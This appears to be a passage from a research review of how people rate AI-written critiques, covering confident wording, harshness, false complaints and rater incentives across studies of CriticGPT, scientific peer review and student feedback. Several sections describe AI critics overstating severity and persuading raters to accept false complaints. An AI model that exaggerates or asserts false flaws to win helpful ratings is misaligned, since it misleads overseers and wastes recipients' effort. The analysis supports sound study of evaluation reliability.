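Crowdworkers reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only 9% as often in the assertive ones, even though they had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

Crowdworkers also overlooked problems they could have spotted without looking anything up, so trust in the facts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found that 10.5% of the assertive answers repeated themselves, but crowdworkers noticed repetition in only 1.2%. For answers written with no instruction about tone, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Perhaps people read confident prose less carefully.

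But the experiment didn't hold content fixed. Each instruction produced a new answer, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer included a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, then explained how to make regular gin instead. Its assertive answer gave a recipe for sloe gin. The disclaimer would alert readers to be suspicious, but the cautious answer was also less useful.

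The error rates from the researchers' own checks are also imprecise. Judging from the percentages, they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, so the 12.5% error rate for cautious answers represents about six answers with errors. They also knew what they were testing, which may have affected their judgements.

More assertive answers got higher overall quality ratings. The correlation was 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which causes which. The question raters answered may explain some of the correlation, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive.

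In another part of the study, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer to a completely different request. They marked these answers as less factual, even though they were asked to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts. A rater impressed by a critic's confidence could make the opposite mistake and accept a false complaint.

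### From answers to critiques

In this experiment, people overlooked more errors in assertive answers. They may also overlook more false complaints in assertive critiques, and may then rate those critiques as more helpful, but the experiment did not test either inference. A direct test would give raters confidently and cautiously worded versions of the same complaints, some true and some false.

The effect may be weaker for critiques because the rater knows from the complaint where to look. Checking whether one line of code divides by zero takes much less work than checking every fact in a how-to guide. Confident wording probably matters most for obscure complaints, such as one about the behaviour of a library the rater has never used, and least when raters have a description of the bug to compare the complaint with.

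The instructions to raters can also penalise hedging. In the *Nature* study, even a slight doubt counted against a complaint, so a critic that writes "this may be wrong" could cause a scientist to reject a correct complaint.

But hedging doesn't always lower a rating. The padded NeurIPS reviews scored higher despite phrases like "in my opinion", although their extra length may have outweighed a small penalty for hedging.

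### Overstated severity in CriticGPT's critiques

The CriticGPT critique with the warning about read-only mode, published by McAleese and colleagues, contains other exaggerations. One is that printing a message when something goes wrong "can expose internal workings or data". Another is that the way the function catches errors can lead to "undefined behavior or security risks".

Strong language is sometimes accurate. One CriticGPT critique of an encryption program uses the word "dangerous" for skipping the check that a message hasn't been altered. The word is fair because an attacker could then change an encrypted message undetected. A rater with little knowledge of security would have trouble telling a justified warning like this from an exaggerated one.

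The exaggerated complaints also contain many hedges. CriticGPT states each problem as fact but uses words like "could" and "can" to describe the harm. These claims about harm are hard to refute, because almost any code could cause a vulnerability in some circumstances. Training a critic to sound less certain therefore wouldn't necessarily stop it from exaggerating.

These critiques have no published ratings, so it isn't known whether the overstatements raised their scores. They plausibly could have, because a rater who is unsure how much a flaw matters may accept the critique's assessment. However, OpenAI's instructions favoured accuracy, so raters who noticed an exaggeration had good reason to give the critique a lower rating.

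### Teachers and wrong grades

A grade that is too low also overstates how bad the work is, without any words. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct such grades in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient.

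The researchers also randomly told teachers that the grade came from either a human colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the table shows how far these were from the fair grade on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Error in the proposed grade | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
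|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the gap was 22% larger after adjusting for differences between teachers, subjects and counties, and about 14% larger without the adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

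Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the proposed grade was too lenient than when it was too harsh, under both labels. The AI label made teachers more likely to let harsh errors stand, but they still let lenient errors stand more often.

Even the comparison between harsh and lenient errors is hard to interpret, because some teachers may just be generous. Generosity moves a grade closer to the fair one when the proposed grade is too low and further from it when the proposed grade is too high. The comparison between labels avoids this problem because both groups of teachers saw the same work and the same proposed grade.

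The researchers suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent. They estimate that the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh errors. But teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying what they had already decided. The paper also contradicts itself. According to one passage, teachers considered human graders more able in both scenarios, but according to another, the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

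The teachers judged a number, so the experiment can't show how people respond to harsh wording or a written complaint. It does suggest that people may be slower to correct an exaggeration when they know a model made it. This could have affected the AAAI-26 survey, where the reviews were labelled, but not OpenAI's blind comparisons.

Exaggerations in most real critiques are also harder to spot than the wrong grades in this experiment, where teachers only had to count correct answers. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that more ambiguity could make people either rely more on the AI or think more for themselves.

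### Why negative reviewers seem clever

The idea that harshness signals competence goes back to "Brilliant but Cruel", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile. According to The Dish (2014), Amabile took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each excerpt to make a positive and a negative version. She showed the excerpts to 55 students, who thought the negative reviewer was smarter and more competent, but also crueller and less warm.

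Amabile's paper reports two studies, which also used excerpts from real positive and negative reviews. According to Bakadesuyo's summary in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, the negative reviewers seemed more intelligent and expert even when independent judges considered the positive review better and more forceful. So negativity can make a reviewer seem more intelligent even when the wording is not more forceful.

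This result is weak evidence about ratings of critiques. The students judged how intelligent the reviewer was, not how useful the review was. They also compared praise with criticism, whereas raters usually choose between critiques that are all negative. Unless the students had read the books, they couldn't check what the reviewers said, so they had little to judge by except the tone.

No one appears to have directly replicated Amabile's studies, and research on product reviews suggests that the effect has limits. *Are Critics More Credible?* (Kim and Goodman, 2023) reports that people find negative reviewers less credible where positive reviews are the norm. This probably matters less for critiques, because readers expect a critique to be negative.

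Very emotional language can also backfire. Orlova, Friedlander and colleagues (2025) describe a 2016 study by Folse and colleagues, in which emotional language in consumer reviews, such as exclamation marks and extreme wording, reflected poorly on reviewers who seemed to be novices. Readers may attribute an expert's harshness to high standards but an amateur's to bad temper. If so, a model's harsh critique will get higher ratings from people who already think the model is competent.

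A rude critique could benefit more when raters see it beside a polite one than when they score it alone. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt, in *You want to appear competent?*, studied the "compensation effect", in which people who compare two groups tend to see the less warm one as more competent. Rude critiques could gain from side-by-side comparison if people judge critics the same way. This is speculative, since a rater who sees both critiques can also check whether the rude one found more problems.

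Wanting to seem clever may also make human critics harsher. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes experiments from 1982 in which people gave more negative evaluations when they felt insecure about their intellectual standing or expected a higher-status audience. A person hired to write critiques for more senior colleagues may therefore be harsh for reasons unrelated to the work being critiqued. The same could be true of raters, since OpenAI had more experienced people check samples of their ratings. But a rater who was equally harsh about all four critiques on the screen would still rate the same one highest.

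### When harshness lowers a rating

Amabile's students had no stake in the books being reviewed, unlike people whose own work is under review. Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues, in *Subtly offending feedback*, explain that negative feedback is hard to deliver in a way recipients accept because it may threaten their self-esteem. Authors also tend to rate unfavourable reviews of their papers lower, so a harsh review could be rated lower for both its verdict and its tone.

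Harshness should therefore raise a critique's rating most when the rater has no connection to the work and can't easily check the complaints, and lower it most when the rater wrote the work. The rating form matters too. An insult should directly lower the score for constructive feedback on the NeurIPS form, while on the OpenAI form it would mainly affect the overall rating.

Paid raters who compare critiques of a model's code probably have only a weak dislike of harsh feedback, because they didn't write the code. The dislike is probably strong among researchers who rate model-written reviews of their own papers. Programmers who read automated comments on their own code fall somewhere in between. They may take a blunt comment from a tool less personally than one from a colleague, but they still have to decide whether to change something they wrote.

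Recipients may object to rudeness without objecting to certainty. A programmer could resent the remark about beginners and still prefer "this crashes" to "this may crash", because a definite statement is easier to act on. Overstated severity is a separate problem because it wastes the recipient's time. If a critic says that a bug makes the program unusable, the programmer may drop other work to fix it and then find that the program almost never receives an empty list. The programmer will probably trust the critic less next time, but a paid rater who has moved on to the next critique may never learn that the complaint was exaggerated.

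## Complaints that are wrong but rated helpful

A helpful rating says something about correctness only if the rater checked the complaint properly in the first place.

A critic might say of two programs, "This crashes on an empty list, because it divides by the list's length." Both programs contain the same line of division, but the first has no protection against empty lists, while the second rejects them forty lines earlier. The complaint is therefore true of the first program and false of the second. A rater who looks only at the cited line will accept it both times.

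This is why Saunders and colleagues worry about misleading critiques of good answers. To reject such a critique, a rater has to spend time rereading the answer and know enough to understand it.

### What makes a false complaint hard to reject

Raters can reject some false complaints in seconds, without opening the original passage. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, one summary misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the model wrote five complaints about the word. The rater accepted the three that gave the right spelling and rejected the two that suggested adding an "l" or an "a".

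CriticGPT's critique of the encryption program is much harder to judge. It rightly warns that the program skips the check for altered messages, and it also warns that the program loads its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one comment in this critique describes a bug that doesn't exist, but they don't say which. The warning about the name is the likelier mistake, since anyone can see from the code that the program skips the check. To be certain, a rater would need to know or look up how the two libraries name their packages.

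Complaints that something is missing are hard to check because the critic can't quote absent text, and the rater has to read the whole answer to confirm the omission. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air quality in China for not correcting climate models' known underestimation of fine-particle pollution in the region. The critique quoted the paper's description of its method. But the paper does correct for this bias, with an equation in lines 489 to 496, and the scientist who rated the complaint cited those lines and rejected it. A rater who read only the quoted sentence would have had no reason to reject the complaint.

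A rater can also verify every fact in a complaint and still be wrong to accept it. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because CERN keeps that information internally and nobody expects authors to publish it. A rater from another field could confirm that the details were missing and reasonably call the complaint helpful.

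Scientists in the study left 260 optional comments about the models' weaknesses. The largest group (54 comments) was about complaints that ignored the norms of the field, and another 37 were about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. The scientists chose what to comment on, so these counts don't show how often each mistake occurs.

### The intended-flaw check

A study can measure how often people accept false complaints only if someone knows what is wrong with the answer. Saunders and colleagues used the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries. These writers had to make each summary clearly wrong but slow for readers to recognise as wrong, for example by contradicting an obscure part of the passage or leaving out an important detail that readers easily overlook. Each writer also recorded a critique of the intended flaw, usually just one.

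The writers later judged the complaints that other readers submitted. Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them, and made 0.96 valid complaints per summary, up from 0.62. These increases are about 2.5 and 3 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Of the complaints people submitted, 27% were invalid without the model's critiques and 29% were invalid with them. People working alone wrote their own complaints, so a persuasive model did not cause their mistakes. People with assistance took most of their complaints from the model and edited only 15% of those. The totals imply that they submitted about 0.50 more complaints per summary, of which 0.34 were valid. The additional complaints were therefore about 68% valid, slightly below the 73% for people working alone.

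People apparently checked the model's critiques quickly. In an early trial they spent 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw eight critiques or none, so they must have spent less time searching when they had critiques to check. They also saw the model's prediction of how helpful each critique was, and a high score may have led them to accept a complaint without much thought. If so, it did little harm here, since the share of valid complaints barely fell.

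We can't tell from the check how many false complaints readers rejected, because the writers didn't judge the critiques that readers passed over. Readers submitted an average of 1.35 complaints per summary after seeing up to eight critiques. If most of the critiques they passed over were false, they filtered them well, but if most were true, they may have been choosing almost at random.

The writers were also imperfect judges. They knew the passage and the planted flaw well, but a writer who meant to include only one flaw might be reluctant to admit a second. Readers who rated a complaint about that second flaw as helpful would then seem more gullible than they were.

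A bigger limitation is that every summary in the check had a serious flaw. A good summary has none, so any complaint of a serious flaw in it is false. The share of invalid complaints would probably be higher for good summaries, but nobody ran the check on them.

Saunders and colleagues used the honest summaries in another test. Each misleading summary had an honest counterpart by the same writer. The model wrote critiques of both, and a program guessed that the honest summary was the one whose best critique had the lower predicted helpfulness. If raters called critiques helpful mainly when they exposed serious flaws, this should have worked well. It worked better as the model wrote more critiques, but it never matched the simpler method of having the model predict directly whether each summary had a flaw. The researchers suspect that predicted helpfulness favours nitpicks, which can be true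 of an honest summary, so false complaints may not explain all of the failures.

### Answers that somebody had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on "flawless" ChatGPT answers, which had no planted flaws. Raters who read its critiques marked down 24% of the answers it flagged, while second raters without critiques marked down 6% of all the answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged, so these rates can't be compared directly. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, raters with critiques marked down 6% of the total, the same as raters without them. If it flagged half, they marked down 12%, or twice as many.

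CriticGPT may also have flagged the worse answers. Suppose it flagged half of all the answers, including every one that unaided raters would have marked down. Unaided raters would then have marked down 12% of the flagged answers, so reading the critique would account for 12 of the 24 percentage points, not the 18 in the raw comparison.

The critiques may have helped raters detect real flaws, persuaded them of false ones, or both. In a hypothetical example, 15% of the flagged answers have a serious flaw, and raters who read the critique confirm nine in ten of these, which accounts for 13.5 of the 24 points. The other 10.5 points could come from raters accepting about one in eight of the false alarms. Persuasion could therefore account for over two fifths of the apparent discoveries even if raters reject most false alarms.

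The raters' task may have encouraged this. They had to judge whether a specific complaint was right, while the second raters without critiques had to look for problems themselves. CriticGPT's complaints may also have been less reliable than usual, because it had learned to criticise code and most of the answers weren't code.

On the other hand, raters saw no serious problem in 76% of the flagged answers, so they weren't simply deferring to the critic. The reward model's scores also seem to have reflected real differences between critiques. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised answers whose critiques scored highly, raters were more likely to catch a problem and the critiques contained fewer false complaints. This is encouraging, although people presumably also decided which complaints were false.

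People who edited CriticGPT's drafts could run the code and consult manuals, yet the edited critiques still contained more nitpicks and false complaints than critiques people wrote alone. Some of the remaining complaints may have been true but trivial. Still, even with time and tools, people seem to remove only some of a model's false complaints.

Researchers could separate detection from persuasion by showing some raters a sound answer with a critique known to be false. How often those raters mark the answer down would measure persuasion alone.

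### Two programs, one of them correct

Contest programs can be judged without relying on a rater's opinion, because each one either passes the tests or fails them. McAleese and colleagues used such programs in the experiment where critiques didn't significantly help people pick the correct program within 20 minutes. They took problems that ChatGPT could rarely solve and had it try many times, then paired a solution that passed with one that failed and had a critic criticise both.

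Each pair contained one critique of a working program and one of a broken program, and raters had to tell which was which. Any claim in the first critique that the program gives wrong results was almost certainly false.

The researchers suspect the critic missed the bugs because it had only one attempt at criticising each solution, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions good enough to puzzle people.

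The result is weak evidence that raters resist false complaints. Raters saw critiques of both programs, so a false complaint about the broken program could have offset an equally false one about the working program. A harder test would show raters only a critique of the working program and measure how often they switched away from that program.

The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4, and it did not use the search that lengthens CriticGPT's critiques. A 2026 model would probably find more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become useful with better critics, because raters' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so critiques could help them a lot.

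Saunders and colleagues got a similarly disappointing result with summaries. They asked people to compare answers and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five other people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

These results look worse for model-written critiques than the 24% does, partly because success was defined differently. A critique of a "flawless" answer succeeded whenever a rater agreed with it, but in the contest experiment it succeeded only if the rater chose the program that worked. The contest problems were also harder. They could leave people unsure after twenty minutes, whereas an ordinary chat answer may contain a mistake that anyone can confirm once a critique mentions it.

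### Specialists judging single complaints

Most scientific papers can't be checked by running tests, so the best available judge is usually a specialist. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 specialists rated 2,960 complaints about 82 papers, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The models wrote their critiques in December 2025. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct complaints (0 to 2) | Fully positive (top marks on all three questions) |
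|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The models were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the top-rated human reviewer. All three differences are statistically significant, though the one for GPT-5.2 is only barely so (p = 0.046). The prompt included a warning that experts would check the models' claims and an instruction to avoid speculation when uncertain, but the scientists still rejected about one complaint in six.

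The gap partly reflects how the study defined the top-rated reviewer. Each scientist chose the best human reviewer of a paper after rating that reviewer's complaints, so a reviewer with several false complaints was less likely to be chosen. A typical human reviewer is probably closer to the models. When every paper counts equally, the lowest-rated human reviewers were correct less often than any model. When every complaint counts equally instead, they were correct 86.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 was correct 86.9% of the time.

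The models' correct complaints were more significant, probably in part because the prompt had asked for major issues only. GPT-5.2 also had a higher share of fully positive complaints than the top-rated human, and the difference was statistically significant. The other two models' shares did not differ significantly from that reviewer's. Scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of papers. They could reasonably reject some of its complaints and still give it that rating, so a high rating for a whole review doesn't mean that every complaint in it is correct.

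A single specialist decided whether the complaints were correct for 55 of the papers, and two specialists did so for the other 27. The specialists chose papers they felt qualified to judge. The study had no planted flaws to test their verdicts against, and it left out the authors' replies to their reviewers.

They also had limited time. They spent 469 hours on about 3,870 verdicts, or roughly seven minutes per complaint, including the time to read the paper, which typically ran to 8,500 words before any supplementary files. That is enough to compare a complaint with a passage, but not to repeat an analysis. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had inspected a paper's code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes so long. Such a reviewer could easily accept a false complaint about code.

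When two scientists judged the same complaint, they disagreed about correctness 14% of the time, which is more than the gap between the top-rated human and any of the models. The gap can still be real, because random disagreement mostly cancels out over hundreds of complaints. But if scientists tend to trust complaints with several quotations, for example, the models' true accuracy is lower than the figures in the table. The rule that any slight doubt makes a complaint incorrect has the opposite effect, because it lowers the measured accuracy.

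Checking whether someone else raised the same complaint doesn't help much. The scientists accepted 84.4% of the model-written complaints that matched a human reviewer's and 81.8% of those that didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When a helpful rating is evidence of correctness

Suppose a share *p* of a critic's complaints is correct, and that raters accept correct complaints with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*. The share of accepted complaints that are correct is then

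p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The table applies this to a critic that is usually right and one that is usually wrong. The acceptance rates in the first and last columns are invented. Those in the middle column come from the *Nature* study, in which one scientist accepted 93% of the model-written complaints that another scientist had called correct and 46% of those called incorrect. These rates are a rough guide, since the other scientist wasn't always right.

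| Complaints that are correct | Rater can check (a = 95%, b = 10%) | Specialists (a = 93%, b = 46%) | Rater cannot check (a = b = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 70% | 34% | 20% |

A helpful rating is strong evidence that a complaint is correct if the rater can check the complaint. Otherwise, a complaint rated helpful is no more likely to be correct than any other complaint from the same critic. The critic's share of helpful ratings then measures how plausible its complaints seem, and confident wording may be enough to raise that share.

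The bottom row matters most for good answers, because a critic that has to complain about a good answer will mostly be wrong. Even if a rater catches nine out of ten false complaints, 30% of the complaints they accept will be false. The same rating is therefore weaker evidence that a complaint is correct when the answer is good, and raters often don't know in advance whether it is.

A single critique can contain some complaints that a rater can verify and some that they can't. A rater of the encryption program could confirm the skipped check from the code but have no idea whether the complaint about the library's name is right. A description of a reference bug helps raters verify only the complaint that matches it, so they can rate a critique highly for finding that bug without examining its other complaints.

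## Who does the rating

Four kinds of people commonly rate critiques. They differ in how well they know the answer and in what they stand to gain or lose.

| Rater | What they know | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The person whose work is criticised | the work in detail, and what they meant by it | a publication or a grade, their pride, and the labour of making changes |
| The writer of a competing critique | the work, and the flaws they found in it themselves | how good their own critique looks beside the others |
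| An uninvolved expert | the field, and as much of the work as they have time to read | very little |
| A paid contractor | general skills, sometimes without knowledge of the particular subject | their pay, and passing spot checks |

The people who know the work best usually also care most about what the critique says. One person can also fill two of these roles. For example, the contractors who inserted bugs for OpenAI were paid raters, and they also ranked their own critiques against a model's.

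### Authors and reviews that recommend rejection

At NeurIPS 2022, 3,429 authors rated human-written reviews of their own papers. The other raters were 2,395 people who had reviewed the same papers, 493 meta-reviewers, and 1,423 people with no connection to the papers. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors clearly gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, while the other groups' ratings showed no strong trend with the recommendation.

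Five earlier studies, including one of Elsevier journals and one of the CVPR 2012 conference, had found that authors are happier with favourable reviews. None of them addressed the other explanations, such as that favourable reviews might actually be better or longer, or that authors who get many of them might be generous raters.

Goldberg and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, where one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review could be at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors had to have rated each review, and those people's average scores for the two reviews had to be within a point of each other.

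This left 418 pairs. The author gave the accepting review the higher score in 82% of them, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 79% to 85%). The average gap was 1.41 points on the seven-point scale, about two and a half times the 0.56 points that padding added. The tau values for the two effects, 0.82 and 0.64, are harder to compare, because in the accept/reject comparison one author scored both reviews, so differences in leniency cancel out.

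Authors also marked the rejecting review down on all four criteria. The gap was largest for whether the review supported its evaluations (1.28 points on the scale from −2 to 2), which an author can easily dispute. It was smallest for coverage, but still 0.97 points, even though it is harder to dispute whether a review discusses the paper's presentation.

The matching rules out generous authors, easy papers and large differences in length as explanations. It is less effective at ruling out differences in quality, because outsiders could still have rated the accepting review up to a point higher. Even if they had done so in every pair, that would account for only 1 of the 1.41 points. The outside averages are noisy, so some pairs probably differed in quality by more than a point. Those differences would favour the accepting reviews only if accepting reviews were better in general, and the outsiders'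 ratings show no sign of that.

A more serious possibility is that authors notice things outsiders miss. A reviewer who misunderstands a paper is probably more likely to reject it, and the author is best placed to recognise the misunderstanding. Some of the gap could therefore come from authors' knowledge of their papers rather than their resentment. To find out, researchers would have to change only a review's recommendation and keep its complaints the same.

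The matched pairs also come only from papers with mixed reviews. An author may be especially annoyed by a rejecting review when another reviewer liked the paper, so the gap might be smaller for papers that everyone rejected. On the other hand, these ratings had no consequences for anyone. If conferences used authors' ratings to reward reviewers, authors would have a reason to mark down reviewers who opposed their papers, and reviewers would have a reason to be lenient.

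All of this concerns human-written reviews that end in a recommendation. Many model-written critiques only list flaws, so the author has no explicit verdict to resent. But a long list of serious flaws still implies one, and nobody seems to have measured whether authors react to an implied verdict the same way.

### The AAAI-26 survey

The largest survey of how people rate model-written reviews comes from the AAAI-26 conference, where every paper in the full review phase got one review from a system based on GPT-5 and at least two from people. The system gave no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, who rated both kinds of review.

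Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On the scale from −2 to 2, the biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the paper's presentation (0.54) and to the research design (0.49). The AI reviews did worse on the three criteria that concern faults:

| Fault | How much more respondents attributed it to AI reviews |
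|---|---|
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

So respondents thought the AI reviews found more technical errors but also made more of their own. A longer list of equally reliable complaints would have the same effect. Written comments from 320 respondents included complaints about some of the same faults, such as nitpicking, misreadings and excessive length, but the most common criticism was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly.

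Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Outcome bias may be part of the reason, because an author could blame a human reviewer for recommending rejection but could not blame the AI. At NeurIPS, authors rated reviews that recommended rejection about a point lower on each criterion. If half the human reviews at AAAI-26 recommended rejection, and authors rated the AI reviews as generously as human reviews that recommended acceptance, outcome bias alone would give the AI reviews an advantage of about half a point, which is as large as most of the advantages the survey found. Outcome bias probably isn't the whole explanation, since committee members also leaned towards the AI reviews, and authors whose papers were accepted still found them more thorough.

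The survey's timing may have made authors harsher towards the human reviewers. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase got the survey with the decision. The others got it at the start of the period for replying to reviewers, before they knew the outcome.

The pooled figures have another problem, which is that authors and committee members filled in different forms.

| Respondents | Forms about AI reviews | Forms about human reviews |
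|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members and area chairs | 129 | 446 |

Authors supplied 29% of the ratings of AI reviews but 65% of the ratings of human ones. If authors rated every review, AI or human, half a point lower than committee members did, the AI reviews would look about 0.18 points better in the pooled averages simply because of who rated them. On the three faults, harsh authors would make the human reviews look worse, so the AI reviews' true disadvantage would be larger than the survey shows. The separate results for authors and committee members avoid this problem.

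Even if every form was about a different paper, respondents rated fewer than 9% of the conference's 22,977 AI reviews, and authors rated at most 2.5%. People with strong opinions are more likely to fill in an optional form, but it isn't clear which way that pushed the results. Authors returned more than four times as many forms about human reviews as about AI ones. If many of them were complaining about a reviewer, the average rating for human reviews is too low.

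Respondents also knew which review came from a model, and most already had an opinion about AI reviews. Looking back, 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% said they had not. After reading them, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Expectations and verdicts were very similar, which could mean that people had guessed right or that their expectations influenced their judgment. However, 55.6% also said the reviews showed abilities beyond what they had expected from AI.

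Answers about what the AI reviews added were more mixed. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed. But only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Most of these respondents were reviewers, who had their own critiques to defend, so some may have been reluctant to admit that a model changed their minds. Authors didn't have that reason, yet only 34.4% of them agreed that the AI had raised important points the human reviews left out, while 37.6% disagreed.

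### Reviewers who received feedback on their reviews

At ICLR 2025, a model criticised the reviews instead of the papers. After a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague comments, possible misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone, and privately suggested changes. For example, when one reviewer wrote that ICLR might not be a suitable venue for a paper, the system prompted the reviewer to specify which aspects of the work didn't fit.

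*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the recipients. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, the recipients rated the feedback 4.51 for relevance, 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive. Only the relevance score was reliably different from neutral. Recipients also gave an average of 4.39 to the statement that the AI had provided inappropriate feedback, which was not reliably different from neutral either.

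These scores are much less favorable than the AAAI-26 results, although the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The critiques may have been less valuable, since several recipients said the critiques dealt only with wording or asked for things already in the review. Recipients may also have disliked being corrected. More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit their reviews afterwards. This fits either explanation, because they may write better reviews or be surer of themselves.

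Even this lukewarm result may be too favourable. In the survey, 57% of recipients said they had edited their reviews. In the conference's own trial of more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised about a quarter, according to Chen and colleagues. If that quarter refers to reviews that received feedback, the survey respondents were unusually willing to act on it.

### Hiding and revealing the source

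Students also rate critiques of their own work, and several studies didn't tell them whether a person or a model wrote the feedback. These results apply only partly to critiques, because feedback to students contains praise and advice as well as complaints.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, recruited 91 psychology students at a British university and analysed the responses of 82. Each student saw three pieces of feedback on their own statistics assignment. A teaching assistant wrote one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and the third was the teaching assistant's feedback rewritten by Claude. The students rated all three, guessed the source of each, learned the answer, and rated them again. The table shows average scores out of 5 before and after they learned the sources.

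| Question | Claude | Assistant's feedback, rewritten by Claude | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 4.12, then 4.03 | 4.03, then 3.99 | 3.17, then 3.25 |
| Objective | 4.11, then 4.01 | 4.07, then 4.08 | 3.31, then 3.39 |
| Genuine | 4.11, then 3.67 | 3.82, then 3.84 | 3.19, then 3.32 |
| Credibility of the provider | 3.28 (asked only afterwards) | 4.04 (asked only afterwards) | 4.18 (asked only afterwards) |

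Once students knew the source, Claude's feedback lost 0.44 points for genuineness, but its scores for usefulness and objectivity hardly changed, and it still scored well above the assistant's on all three questions. These ratings of the feedback itself support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that students showed a strong bias against AI once they knew the source.

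The question about the provider gives the stronger evidence of bias. Students considered the assistant much more credible than Claude, even though they had just rated Claude's feedback as more useful. Rating the critic can therefore produce the opposite ranking from rating the critique. Because the students never rated credibility with the source hidden, the study can't show how much of that gap came from revealing it.

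The design may also have made the effect of disclosure look too small. Students rated the same texts twice in one sitting and may have repeated their earlier scores to be consistent. It is cleaner to give different people identical feedback under different labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abendschein and colleagues that did this with a fictional AI system. People found the system competent and trustworthy but still rated it below human graders who gave the same feedback. The experiment on Greek teachers and wrong grades also varied only the label, but there the label made teachers slower to correct a grade that was too harsh.

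When the source of the feedback was hidden, only 32 of the 82 students (39%) correctly identified Claude's, and guessing would have produced about 33%. So their preference for Claude's feedback probably had little to do with opinions about AI. Length may have affected it, however, because each assistant marked about 30 students and had to write only two or three lines on these questions.

Studies differ on whether students prefer feedback from people or from models. Zhang and colleagues mention one in which 87.2% of 114 Chinese university students preferred human feedback to ChatGPT's. Liu, Simion and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, found both preferences at the same institution. They showed students three unlabelled pieces of feedback on their own work: one from a small Llama model, one from GPT-4, and one from a teaching assistant or instructor.

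| Course | Students | Preferred Llama | Preferred GPT-4 | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory programming | 176 | 54.5% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 61.3% | 15.0% | 23.8% |
| Writing about AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Seven students are too few to say much about writing courses in general. But their instructor spent about 20 minutes on each student and referred to particular quotations and pages, while staff in the programming course worked to tight deadlines and wrote short summaries. Comparing a model with hurried staff in a large course doesn't show that models give better feedback than people can.

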